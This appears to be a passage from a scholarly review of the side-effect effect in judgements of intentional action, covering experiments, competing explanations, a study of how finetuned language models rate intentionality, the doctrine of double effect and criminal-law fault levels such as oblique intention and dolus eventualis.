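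Kelley prefers Mele's suggestion that acting intentionally always takes some control, but less when the moral stakes are high. Mele and Moser could adopt this by letting the stakes determine what counts as "suitably" reliable, and Shepherd could adopt it by letting the stakes determine how reliable a good plan has to be. However, Fred's chance of success was one in ten billion. A threshold low enough to include his case would exclude almost nothing, so the view hardly differs from Nadelhoffer's unless it measures control by something other than the chance of success.

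The suggestion also doesn't fully explain the difference between means and ends. Brown is exactly as likely to roll the six as to kill Smith, and Smith's life is at stake in both. Kelley could reply that killing needs assessment more urgently than rolling a six, and so has a lower threshold. But students also distinguished between winning an ordinary dice game and rolling the six that won it, and neither needs much assessment.

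Quillien instead proposes that people judge how strongly the agent's desire caused the outcome. In one of Quillien's experiments, Joan pulls a lever that sends a deadly arrow down one of ten paths at random. She wants to kill Bill, who is on path eight, and the arrow kills him. Participants agreed more strongly that she killed Bill intentionally (an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) than that she intentionally sent the arrow down path eight (2.6). They also agreed more strongly that Bill died because she wanted to kill him (5.4) than that the arrow went down path eight because she wanted it to (2.7).

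This makes sense if people imagine what would have happened had Joan wanted something else. If she hadn't wanted to kill Bill, she would have left the lever alone and he would have lived. But if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three, she would have pulled the same lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight.

The explanation is incomplete, because Quillien found a smaller difference between means and ends in a story about winning a car, but no difference in the causal ratings. A definition in these terms would also have to specify how strong the causal link must be and explain why, as participants' ratings implied, an unskilled murderer's desire is a stronger cause than an unskilled competitor's.

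Blame might explain both kinds of rating. If people call lucky killings intentional because they want to blame the killer, Mele and Moser and Shepherd can keep their definitions, but they must also explain the mistake. Mele's first explanation did badly when Nadelhoffer reminded students that people can be to blame for what they do unintentionally. Cova describes another explanation, in which people distort their judgements about an agent's mind and causal role to justify blaming or praising him. A reminder might do little to correct that kind of mistake.

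Fred's two guesses at the nuclear plant provide some evidence for this reading. The odds are the same and thousands of lives are at stake in both, but students were much more willing to say he entered the code intentionally when he was causing a disaster. A threshold that depended only on how much was at stake would be the same in both cases. Kelley can explain the difference by adding that bad acts have priority for assessment. Her view and the blame view then predict much the same answers but differ on whether those answers are correct. Quillien's participants each read all four stories about the marksman and still gave different ratings, which suggests they weren't just overlooking his lack of skill. Their wish to blame him may still have influenced the ratings.

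Brown's revolver is still a problem for anyone who keeps a fixed threshold, since a one-in-six chance would fall short of most thresholds, yet nearly everyone thinks he kills Smith intentionally. Perhaps the overall odds are a poor measure of his control. Brown knows where Smith is and aims well, so the only thing he leaves to chance is whether the gun fires. The builder leaves to chance whether he is drilling in the right place, and it is more natural to deny that he strikes the post intentionally, even though his odds are not much worse than Brown's.

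## Experiments on whether people call tolerated side effects intentional

Moral considerations affect judgements about side effects even when luck plays no part. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Knobe published in 2003, with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Knobe randomly gave each person one of two short stories. In the harm story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He adds that he only wants as much profit as possible, and tells the company to go ahead. It does, and the programme harms the environment as predicted. The help story has almost the same wording, but the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

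Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, and said whether he had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment. Eighty-two per cent said he harmed it intentionally, but only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

To check that people's views of companies and pollution didn't explain this result, Knobe gave 42 people a military story. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends a squad to the top, knowing this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. In the first version, 77 per cent said he intentionally put them in the line of fire, and in the second, 30 per cent said he intentionally took them out of it. Over the two experiments, participants gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 points of blame and the helpful ones 1.4 points of praise.

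Neither of the main dichotomies predicts these answers. If people do intentionally only what they plan, the chairman neither harms nor helps the environment intentionally. If they also do intentionally whatever they knowingly do, he does both intentionally, since the vice-president told him what would happen. Most participants' answers fit the first view when he helps and the second when he harms. Duff's account comes closer, because it holds that people intentionally bring about the expected effects they have to answer for, and the chairman has nothing to answer for when he helps.

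The result has held up well. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. They found a larger difference than in the park experiment, with 90.5 per cent calling the harm intentional and 7.5 per cent the help. The difference was smaller among first-generation immigrants, who were about ten percentage points less likely than other Germans of similar background to call the harm intentional, and about eleven points more likely to call the help intentional. It was larger among managers. The researchers compared many characteristics without prior hypotheses, so these variations need confirming.

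Other researchers have found the asymmetry in Hindi speakers, young children, people with Asperger's syndrome and patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. But in a 2017 comparison of eight cultures, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat found the reverse in rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu, where people were more likely to call the good side effect intentional.

### "Intentionally", "knowingly" and "his intention"

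In 2004, Knobe tested whether people think the chairman intended the harm, which the chairman experiment doesn't show. He asked some of 63 people whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and others whether it was his intention to harm it. In the harm story, 87 per cent said he harmed it intentionally, but only 29 per cent said it was his intention. In the help story, the figures were 20 per cent and zero. Only about 16 people answered each question, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 87 and 29 per cent is too large to put down to chance.

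Nadelhoffer cited this kind of evidence against the Simple View. Results from Poland make one possible defense of that view less convincing, which is that "his intention" suggests the chairman's main purpose, so people could deny that the side effect was his intention and still think he intended it. Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz report a survey of 1,074 Polish speakers, each of whom read one of the stories and answered one version of the question. Polish has no exact equivalent of "intentionally", so the survey used several adverbs, as well as the verbs for intending and wanting.

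| Question about the chairman | Yes, harm story | Yes, help story |
|---|---|---|
| Did he harm (help) the environment? | 94% | 78% |
| Did he do so knowingly (*świadomie*)? | 90% | 52% |
| Did he do so deliberately (*z rozmysłem*)? | 84% | 6% |
| Did he do so intentionally (*umyślnie*)? | 80% | 20% |
| Did he do so purposefully (*celowo*)? | 51% | 11% |
| Did he intend to? | 39% | 5% |
| Did he want to? | 36% | 3% |

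*Umyślnie* is the closest of these words to "intentionally", and twice as many people accepted it for the harm as said that the chairman intended the harm. (Its figure for the help story is harder to interpret, because Polish speakers normally use the word only of bad acts.)

The row for "knowingly" is the most surprising. Almost half of the people asked denied that the chairman knowingly helped the environment, even though the vice-president had just told him that the programme would help it. So the asymmetry isn't limited to "intentionally", and an explanation that applied only to that word would be incomplete.

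### A moral element in the concept, or distortion by blame

Knobe's first explanation, as Cova sets it out, was that the concept of intentional action helps us work out who deserves praise and blame. Someone who knowingly does harm usually deserves blame, but people deserve praise for a benefit only if they were aiming at it. A concept designed for this purpose would count a bad effect as intentional if the agent foresaw it, and a good effect only if the agent was trying to bring it about. On this explanation, people who give different answers about the two chairmen are using the word "intentional" correctly.

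People's own values seem to affect their answers, which supports the idea that these judgments have a moral element. Cova, in *Unconsidered intentional actions*, describes a study by Tannenbaum and colleagues of people who think that nobody may trade away the environment. They were more likely than others to say that the chairman harmed it intentionally, and less likely to say that he helped it intentionally. They did not differ from others in how much they thought he wanted to help, so their values seem to have affected their use of "intentionally" without changing what they thought was in his mind.

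But an effect needn't be morally bad for people to call it intentional. In a story by Knobe and Mendlow, a chief executive's programme increases sales in Massachusetts and, as a side effect, decreases them in New Jersey. Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz report that 80 per cent of participants thought she deserved neither praise nor blame, but 75 per cent said she decreased the New Jersey sales intentionally. People also don't always call a bad side effect intentional. Ndubuisi and Byrne (2013), in *Intentionality and Choice*, cite a case in which a town planner's programme to clean up toxic waste increases joblessness. People thought the joblessness was bad but didn't think the planner caused it intentionally.

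Another case suggests that people can respond to a norm they reject. A chief executive in Nazi Germany makes changes that will increase profits, knowing that they will also violate a law that helps the authorities identify people for the concentration camps. He doesn't care about the law. Of the participants, 81 per cent said he violated it intentionally. When the changes fulfilled the law instead, only 30 per cent said he fulfilled it intentionally. Knobe's explanation predicts the opposite result, since participants presumably thought it better to violate such a law than to fulfil it.

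Richard Holton explains these judgments by a difference between breaking norms and following them. A person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but a person conforms to a norm intentionally only if guided by it. This fits the Nazi case and both chairman cases. It doesn't fit the New Jersey case, because no norm forbids a company to sell less there. Cova suggests that the judgments depend on a wider set of expectations about what the agent will want, including moral and legal expectations and the ordinary assumption that executives don't like losing sales. This covers all these cases, but it makes morality only one of several things that can affect the answer.

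Anger at the chairman might also distort people's judgements, as the wish to blame may do in cases of lucky killing. In the German survey, people who called the harm intentional gave him an average of 5.3 points of blame out of 6, and those who didn't gave him 3.7. But we would expect the same correlation if people first judged that he acted intentionally and then blamed him more for it.

The New Jersey case is stronger evidence, because most people saw nobody to blame in it. Ndubuisi and Byrne cite a similar case of a dentist who has to hurt a patient during surgery. People said that the dentist inflicted the pain intentionally but didn't blame him. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, whose emotional reactions are weaker than usual, also show the asymmetry. This is hard to explain if anger causes the asymmetry. People with Asperger's syndrome give the helpful chairman a lot of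 praise but still deny that he helped intentionally. If credit or blame made people say "intentionally", they should have said it of him too.

These cases show that the asymmetry can arise without blame, though blame could still enlarge it when someone has done wrong. Hindriks and colleagues found a link between blame and calling the effect intentional in the harm story, but no such link for praise in the help story. Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz repeated the study with 306 English speakers and found a link in both stories. They calculate that reliably detecting the link in the help story takes about 250 people per group, but Hindriks and colleagues had about 150.

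### What "no" would convey

Adams and Steadman suggested that participants may not really believe the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but say "yes" because "no" would sound like an excuse for him. If so, the asymmetry should disappear when people answer a question to which "no" wouldn't sound like an excuse.

Knobe's 2004 paper includes a test of this kind. We normally use "in order to" only for intentional acts, so it would be wrong to say that a man who trips on his way to the fridge "tripped in order to get a beer". Knobe asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment in order to increase profits. On a scale from −3 ("sounds wrong") to +3 ("sounds right"), the sentence about harming averaged +0.6 and the one about helping −1. Rejecting the sentence about harming wouldn't excuse anyone, so Adams and Steadman's explanation doesn't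 predict this difference. But +0.6 is not far above the midpoint, and people seem much less comfortable with the sentence about harming than with "he harmed it intentionally".

A more direct test lets people condemn the chairman without calling the harm intentional. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood offered participants a statement that he harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and that he was responsible and to blame. Participants tended to agree with it, and Lindauer and Southwood concluded that they had cancelled the effect.

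Sytsma and colleagues suspected that participants had agreed with the condemnation of the chairman without endorsing the accompanying denial that he acted intentionally. They had already found that more people preferred a statement combining the condemnation with "intentionally". In a further study, 54 people first rated a statement that the chairman knowingly did harm and was to blame, then a separate statement that he did it intentionally. They no longer needed the word "intentionally" to condemn him, since the first statement had let them do that, but most still agreed with the second. No participant accepted the first statement but rejected the second. This is good evidence that people mean what they say when they call the harm intentional.

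The last two of the six studies in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, by Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle, seem to count against the view that people consider tolerated side effects intentional. Cova reports that when participants chose the most accurate description of what the chairman did from options using "knowingly", "willingly", "purposefully" or "intentionally", 86 per cent chose "knowingly" and only 1 per cent chose "intentionally".

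Cova tested what this task measures by changing the story so that the chairman harmed the environment as a means of making a profit. Almost every philosopher agrees that people bring about their means intentionally, but participants still rarely chose "intentionally". Choosing "knowingly" as the best description therefore doesn't imply that "intentionally" is false, just as someone may choose "robin" over "bird" as the most accurate description of a robin without doubting that it is a bird. The results do show that most people wouldn't pick the word "intentionally" themselves, which researchers can't learn by offering only that word.

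### Two readings of the question

Another possibility is that people mean what they say but use "intentionally" in more than one sense. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski asked participants to explain their answers about the chairman. Those who said he acted intentionally tended to mention what he knew, and those who denied it tended to mention his motives. The word may therefore have one sense that requires only foresight and another that requires a motive. If people use the first sense for the harm story and the second for the help story, they can answer differently without thinking that morality affects whether an act is intentional.

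In four experiments, Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020, *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*) tested whether people interpret the question differently when a side effect is harmful than when it is helpful. Participants who read about a harmful side effect thought they were being asked whether the agent acted intentionally, knowing that harm would follow. Those who read about a helpful one thought they were being asked whether helping was the agent's intentional action, or why the agent acted. The definitions participants gave helped explain their answers. Laurent and colleagues therefore doubt that the asymmetry reveals much about the core concept of intentional action.

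One of Sytsma and colleagues' results also fits this explanation. When 50 people rated several statements side by side, half agreed both that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment and that he did not intentionally harm it but did so knowingly. The more charitable interpretation is that "but he knowingly harmed it" led them to read "intentionally" in the narrower sense in the second statement, though they may have been contradicting themselves.

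The shift can't be due only to the verbs "harm" and "help". Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz asked their English speakers whether the chairman intentionally brought about "the effect on the environment". In the harm story 85 per cent said yes, compared with 25 per cent in the help story. The Polish results are a more serious problem for the idea that people simply switch between reading "intentionally" as "knowingly" and as "with a motive". If they did, they should have agreed that both chairmen acted knowingly, since that word leaves little room for a motive. Perhaps "knowingly" is ambiguous too, but the explanation becomes less attractive with each word that has to change its meaning in the same way.

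It also leaves open why bad effects bring out one reading and good effects the other. Cova answers that we take a word in whichever sense is most relevant. We want to know whether an agent was forced into an effect we expect him to oppose, and whether he acted out of a desire for an effect we expect him to favour. The indifferent chairman was not forced into the bad effect and did not act out of a desire for the good one. Moral expectations then influence which question people answer without being part of either sense. If this is right, each dichotomy describes one use of "intentionally", and it is a mistake to ask which of them matches the ordinary concept.

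### The agent's attitude

The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment, but participants may not believe him in both stories. When he hears that a programme will do damage and approves it without hesitation, he may seem to have something against the environment. People might then call the harm intentional simply because they think he wanted it a little. In the first four of Guglielmo and Malle's studies, judgements about whether an act was intentional varied with what the agent desired, for both moral and non-moral actions.

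The agent's attitude clearly matters. Cova tested this with three versions of the story about filling in a pond, in which Ann knows that she will sadden the children who play there. Thirty people read each version and rated from 1 to 7 whether she made the children sad intentionally. The average was 2.8 when she said she would regret it, 4.2 when she asked why she should care, and 4.4 when she said that the children had always annoyed her. (The regretful version made the children "sad" and the others made them "very sad", so the difference may be due partly to the worse outcome.)

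The builder is sorry to wake his neighbours, whereas the chairman doesn't care about his side effect, so the 82 per cent result in the chairman experiment is weak evidence of how people would judge the builder. Steven Sverdlik tested a closer case, in which a man who has to mow his lawn early knows that he will wake the neighbours. People were again less inclined to call the effect intentional when the man regretted it. Most people would probably say that the builder doesn't wake his neighbours intentionally, but that he would be doing so intentionally if he laughed about it.

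Guglielmo and Malle's own data suggest that attitude doesn't explain the whole asymmetry. Cova points out that, when people thought the agents had the same attitude, they still gave higher ratings for harm than for help. Another finding is also hard to explain by attitude alone: the people with strong environmental values differed from others about whether the chairman helped intentionally, but not about whether he wanted to help. Pettit and Knobe's model, in which people compare the agent's attitude with a default that depends on the outcome, can accommodate both findings, and so can Egré's related account.

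Some researchers think people's judgments depend on how seriously the agent considered the effect. According to Robin Scaife and Jonathan Webber, we assume that the harmful chairman weighed the damage against the profit and gave it little importance, whereas the helpful chairman didn't need to weigh anything. But Ann's regret made people more likely to think that she had taken the children into account, and less likely to say that she made them sad intentionally. Edouard Machery proposes that people count an effect as intentional when the agent accepts it as a cost. This proposal faces a similar problem, because the children's sadness is a greater cost to an Ann who likes them than to one who doesn't.

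Ndubuisi and Byrne suggest instead that a bad side effect makes us notice that the agent had a choice. When profit conflicts with the environment, we readily imagine the chairman refusing, but when the programme does only good, we don't think about the alternative. They found the usual asymmetry when the chairman switched to a new programme, but no significant difference when he stayed with an old one. This experiment counted only 36 students' answers, so it could easily have missed a real but smaller difference. They also gave 60 students stories, including one about an aid charity whose programme would save people from starvation. Even with this good aim, students rated harming the environment as more intentional than helping it.

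No single explanation covers all these results. The evidence is weakest for the idea that people say "intentionally" only to avoid excusing the chairman, and blame is at most a partial cause. The agent's attitude and people's expectations both have an effect, and the expectations may have theirs by changing how people read the question.

### Five outcomes, and what a yes or no can show

Most of these experiments compare one bad side effect with one good one, but researchers have also run two with five outcomes: very bad, somewhat bad, neutral, somewhat good and very good. The results suggest that the usual good and bad effects are two points in a more finely graded pattern, so an explanation that mentions only whether an effect is bad, or whether the agent broke a norm, is at best incomplete. Similarly, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde found that legal experts rated very bad side effects as more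 intentional than somewhat bad ones.

Norms and blame can still play a part, as long as they too come in degrees. Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz argue that they do, since pouring toxic waste into a river is a more serious violation of a norm against harming the environment than failing to use efficient light bulbs.

The percentage of people who call a side effect intentional can't show whether anyone thinks in degrees. A gradual rise with the severity of the harm fits the idea that acts can be more or less intentional, but people who each divide acts into two classes could also produce it if they differ about how bad a foreseen effect must be to count as intentional. For example, 20 out of 100 such people might call a slight harm intentional, 50 a moderate one and 80 a severe one.

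People asked to rate how intentional an act was may instead report how sure they are that it was intentional. To test whether people separate the two, Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz asked 150 English speakers how intentional or unintentional the chairman's act was, and also how far they agreed that it was intentional or unintentional. Someone who thinks acting intentionally is all-or-nothing could be unsure whether the act was intentional, but should still avoid the middle of the scale when rating how intentional it was. Participants spread their answers along both scales in the same way, and the two sets of answers were closely correlated (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The answers alone don't show whether people think an act is more intentional the surer they are that it was intentional, or whether they treated the two questions as one.

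A yes-or-no question is even less suited to testing for a third class, neither intentional nor unintentional. The 77 per cent who denied that the chairman helped the environment intentionally could include people who think he helped it unintentionally and people who think he helped it neither intentionally nor unintentionally.

Some rating scales include "neither intentional nor unintentional" as their midpoint. On Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz's scale, this midpoint was 4 and "very unintentional" was 7. The average rating for helping was 5.2, slightly beyond "somewhat unintentional". Participants therefore leaned towards "unintentional" on average, which is some evidence against the view that good side effects clearly belong in the middle. But the answers varied widely, and an average doesn't show how many people chose the midpoint. Those who did might have meant that the act belonged to a third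 class, that it was halfway along a scale, or that they couldn't decide.

Experimenters would do better to ask separately whether the chairman helped intentionally and whether he helped unintentionally, offer "don't know" as an answer to each question, and count the people who answer no to both. Even then, some of those people might understand the words differently in each question, as Sytsma and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

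Forced-choice experiments can still refute some claims. They showed that people sometimes call side effects intentional, which Mele had denied, and that how good or bad an effect is can change people's answers even when the agent's plan and knowledge stay the same.

### Language models as judges

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested small open versions of the language models Llama, Mistral and Gemma on the same kind of question, before and after finetuning. Finetuning takes a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict how a text continues, and trains it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Half of the 80 scenarios had bad side effects and half had good ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated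 every scenario 283 times, scoring from 0 to 10 how intentionally the agent brought about the side effect.

For comparison, Raimondi and colleagues give ratings from an earlier study by Zucchelli and colleagues, in which 22 people judged 20 of the scenarios.

| Judge | Bad side effects | Good side effects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama, finetuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
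| Mistral, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, finetuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, finetuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The asymmetry was slight in the pretrained models and much larger after finetuning. In a bigger version of Gemma, finetuning increased the difference from 0.39 to 6.07, almost twice the human figure. The finetuned models in the table seem more likely than people to call a foreseen effect intentional, whether it is good or bad. For good side effects, all three models averaged above 6, while people averaged below the midpoint of 5.

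The pretrained models hardly distinguished the two kinds of scenario, but this doesn't show that they judge more impartially, because they may not have been following the instruction to rate the scenarios at all. Testing them on scenarios in which the agent aims at the harm would help settle this. A model that can judge intention should rate those much higher, while one that is just producing plausible numbers should not.

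A language model processes text in a series of layers. Raimondi and colleagues replaced the activity of one layer in each finetuned model with the activity of the same layer in its pretrained version. With the right choice of layer, the difference between the models' judgements of bad and good side effects fell to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. Each model's average score across four general tests fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, although Mistral's score on one of them, TruthfulQA, dropped from 56 to 46 per cent. The same doubt applies to this result, because the change may have removed the influence of morality and left the rest of the model's judgement intact, or it may have made the model insensitive to what the agent did.

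Raimondi and colleagues call the asymmetry a bias and its removal a form of mitigation. Those terms are accurate if acting intentionally depends only on the agent's mind and control over what happens. But if Knobe is right that the goodness or badness of an effect properly matters, a model's use of "intentionally" is incorrect without the asymmetry.

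## What the classification decides in ethics and criminal law

The classification of tolerated side effects matters in practice, because the doctrine of double effect and most systems of criminal law treat some of them differently from intended effects. This moral doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. Philosophers usually trace it to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence provided he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

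The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* takes a standard version from the New Catholic Encyclopedia. A person may cause a bad effect if:

1. the act itself is good or at least morally neutral;
2. he does not will the bad effect but only permits it, and would avoid it if he could get the good effect without it;
3. the bad effect is not what produces the good effect;
4. the good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

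The builder easily meets the first three conditions. There is nothing wrong with drilling as such, he doesn't want to wake anyone, and the handrail would be finished just as soon if the neighbours slept through the noise. The remaining question is whether passing the inspection is worth their lost sleep. Michael Walzer added that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some burden themselves to reduce it, in which case the builder may have to muffle the drill even if that slows him down.

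In *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, Roughley points out that the third condition has an absurd result if it concerns what actually causes what, as it seems to. Suppose that Strategic Bomber destroys the munitions plant, and the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths, which he never planned to use in this way. The bombing would then be wrong because the deaths ended the war, but permissible if it had achieved nothing. The condition makes more sense if it concerns the agent's plan, but then it adds little to the second condition.

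Applying the doctrine therefore requires a line between what an agent intends and what he merely foresees, but not a theory of what he does intentionally. Harman would say that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally, and a defender of the Simple View would deny it. Both can agree that he does not intend their deaths, and so apply the doctrine to him in the same way. They would get different results only if the rule were worded as a ban on killing innocent people "intentionally".

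The experiments on side effects raise a different worry, that people may call a harm intended because they already think the act was wrong. If so, the harm's being intended can't explain why the act was wrong. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where it kills a workman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be readier to say he intended the death than if he had diverted the trolley to save five people. Judging by Knobe's figures, this problem seems smaller for "his intention" than for "intentionally", but not negligible. A defender can reply that we should look at the agent's plan, which doesn't include the workman's death in either case. Saving the flower is wrong here because a flower isn't worth a life, which is a matter for the fourth condition.

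### The closeness problem

Examining an agent's plan helps classify a harm only if we can tell how much the plan includes. In the seventeenth century, Pascal objected that the Jesuits' use of the doctrine let people make almost any act permissible by redirecting their intentions. Anscombe answered that a bomber can't change his plan by thinking about something else. But an agent can describe his plan honestly and still leave out the harm.

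The usual example compares two operations. In one, a doctor removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, and the foetus dies. In the other, a doctor saves a woman in labour by crushing the skull of a foetus trapped in the birth canal. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect have traditionally allowed the first and condemned the second. But the second doctor can truthfully say that he only needs the skull to be smaller and would be delighted if the foetus somehow survived.

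This is the closeness problem. Some harms seem too close to an agent's means to count as side effects, but it is hard to say what closeness is. Roughley considers two answers. On the first, a harm is close enough whenever the means causes it, so the first doctor also intends the death, since removing the womb kills the foetus. On the second, the means has to entail the harm as a matter of meaning, so neither doctor intends the death, because "crushing a skull" doesn't mean "killing". Pruss's appeal to the identity of events, which dealt with the zookeeper's death, doesn't help either, because crushing the skull is a different event from the death it causes.

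Warren Quinn proposed drawing the line elsewhere. In what he called direct agency, someone harms people at least partly by deliberately involving them in something, because their involvement serves his purpose. The harm itself need not be useful to him. The doctor who crushes the skull is a direct agent, but Strategic Bomber is not, because nothing he does depends on the children being there. The builder isn't one either, but he would be if he had locked himself out and drilled to bring a neighbour to the door. He couldn't then excuse himself by saying that he wanted only the neighbour's help and that the lost sleep was no use to him.

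Quinn's distinction is clearer, but it classifies some cases differently from the traditional doctrine. The doctrine is supposed to permit a soldier to throw himself on a grenade to shield others because he merely foresees his death. On Quinn's view, he is a direct agent because he deliberately uses his own body as the shield. Shelly Kagan observes that if someone else had pushed him onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. Quinn can accept this because he thinks direct agency is sometimes permissible, though it takes a greater benefit to justify it. But then something other than the doctrine has to explain why the soldier's sacrifice is permissible.

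### Whether the line matters morally

Roughley thinks the bombing cases do have a clear line between intended and accepted effects, but that the line lacks the moral importance the doctrine gives it. He begins by rejecting the phrase "merely foreseen". Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing she risks an awful hangover. If she is even minimally rational, she accepts the risk as well as predicting it, because she has chosen a package that contains both the drunkenness and the risk. Getting drunk is her aim because it is her reason for choosing the package.

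Roughley argues that this difference does not make people less responsible for the effects they merely accept, nor does it make causing those effects more permissible. He also argues that philosophers often conflate the claim about responsibility with the claim about permissibility.

Roughley argues that we are responsible for what we control, and that control depends on what we know and whether anything compels us. If both bombers are certain that the children will die and both are free to turn back, they have the same control over the deaths. We tend to think otherwise because people usually consider their aims more likely than their side effects. Gill's hangover, for instance, can't be more likely than her getting drunk, since it would result from that. If the two are equally likely, Roughley sees no reason to hold her less responsible for one than for the other.

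He asks how accepting a harm could make an act permissible when nothing else justifies relaxing the prohibition on it. Strategic Bomber thinks that ending the war justifies the deaths. If the bomber is right, that justification is enough to make the bombing permissible. If the bomber is wrong, it would be strange for his mistaken belief to make it permissible.

This argument seems too quick, because the fourth condition already requires the good effect to compensate for the bad one. A defender therefore needn't say that side effects are permissible without justification. She can say that a benefit large enough to justify a harm as a side effect may be too small to justify the same harm as a means. Strategic Bomber can then be right about his own case, and Terror Bomber wrong about his, although the numbers are the same. She still needs a reason why harming people as a means should be harder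 to justify. Quinn's account suggests that the reason is that it makes the victims serve someone else's purpose, but not everyone will find this compelling.

Roughley has another explanation of why the distinction appeals to us. Two dentists perform the same operation and cause the same pain, but one regards the pain as a side effect and the other inflicts it on purpose. We react very differently to them, but we may be judging the dentists rather than the operation. A person's attitudes are our best guide to what he will do next, so we would not want to go back to the second dentist.

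### Purpose and knowledge in English and American law

Criminal lawyers need to distinguish more than intended and foreseen harm, because courts also judge people who knowingly take risks and people who fail to notice them. One of their terms, oblique intention, comes from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. He called a result directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the agent to act, and obliquely intentional if the agent thought it likely but was not moved by the prospect. In these terms, the builder makes the hole with direct intention and wakes the neighbours with oblique intention.

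English judges have since had to decide how likely a result must seem before oblique intention is enough for murder. In 1974 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of Mrs Hyam, who had poured petrol through a letter box and lit it. She wanted to frighten a rival, but the fire killed the rival's daughters. According to Roughley, the Lords disagreed about what "intention" meant, but none of them denied that knowingly taking a high enough risk of causing death could be enough for murder.

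Later judges narrowed the rule. Under *Nedrick* (1986) and *Woollin* (1998), if a defendant wasn't aiming at death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain to result from his act and he realised this. Lawyers have disputed whether such foresight is a form of intention or only evidence of it. Badar, in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, takes it to be a form of intention. Roughley agrees that the legal notion of intention is wider than the everyday one, and calls it "blintention", for "British legal intention", to prevent confusion.

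The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, avoids this stretching of the word by naming four levels of fault:

- **Purpose:** the person's conscious object is to cause the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
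- **Negligence:** the person should have been aware of such a risk.

A lucky success can meet the standard for purpose. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bailey* (1980) that someone acts purposefully if he consciously desires a result, "whatever the likelihood of that result happening". Under that standard, neither Brown's one-in-six chance of killing Smith nor the builder's one-in-ten chance of striking the post would affect whether they acted purposefully.

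Although the Code separates purpose from knowledge, the more important line in both American and English law is between knowledge and recklessness. It accounts for most of the difference between murder and manslaughter. The Law Commission's 1989 draft criminal code for England and Wales set a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for intentionally causing serious personal harm, but five years for causing it recklessly. The draft counted a result as intended if the person knew it would occur, so someone who knowingly maimed a bystander would be classed with someone who did so on purpose. Roughley takes this to support his view that responsibility depends on how probable the agent thought the harm was. It is at least evidence that lawmakers can punish tolerated harms severely without deciding whether the agent aimed at them.

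### Seeing a risk and accepting it

In German criminal law, intent (*Vorsatz*) covers three states of mind. An offender has direct intent in the first degree if he aims at a result. He has direct intent in the second degree, which is equivalent to oblique intention, if he is practically certain the result will occur but does not aim at it. He has *dolus eventualis* if he sees the result as possible and accepts it. According to de Jong's *Theorizing criminal intent* (2011), *dolus eventualis* is the minimum form of intent in most civil-law systems and is absent from most or all common-law systems.

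*Dolus eventualis* covers much of what English lawyers call recklessness. German law has no separate category of recklessness, so it must classify anyone who knowingly takes a risk as acting either with intent or with negligence. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* explains how this came about. In the early nineteenth century the jurist Feuerbach argued that punishment was meant to deter people from willing a crime, which allowed only for direct intention. Later theorists introduced *dolus eventualis* to cover the serious cases that this excluded. English and American judges, by contrast, could define oblique intention narrowly because they could treat other cases as recklessness.

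*Dolus eventualis* is difficult to separate from conscious negligence, because the offender sees the risk in both. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in the 1950s, robbers strangled a man with a leather belt so that they could tie him up. They thought he might die and very much did not want him to, but they carried on and he died. The court held that they had killed him with *dolus eventualis*. In another case, a driver overtakes a truck in fog, knowing that this is extremely dangerous but seriously trusting that nothing will happen, and kills a motorcyclist. *Dolus Eventualis and the Rome Statute Without It?* (Badar, 2009) uses cases like these to compare the main German theories.

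| Theory | What the offender's attitude must be | Robbers | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | He sees the result as possible and approves of it or reconciles himself to it | Intent | Negligence |
| Indifference | He sees the result as possible and does not care whether it occurs | Negligence | Negligence |
| Possibility | He sees the result as a real possibility | Intent | Intent |
| Probability | He thinks the result is likely | Intent | Negligence, unless he thought a crash was likely |

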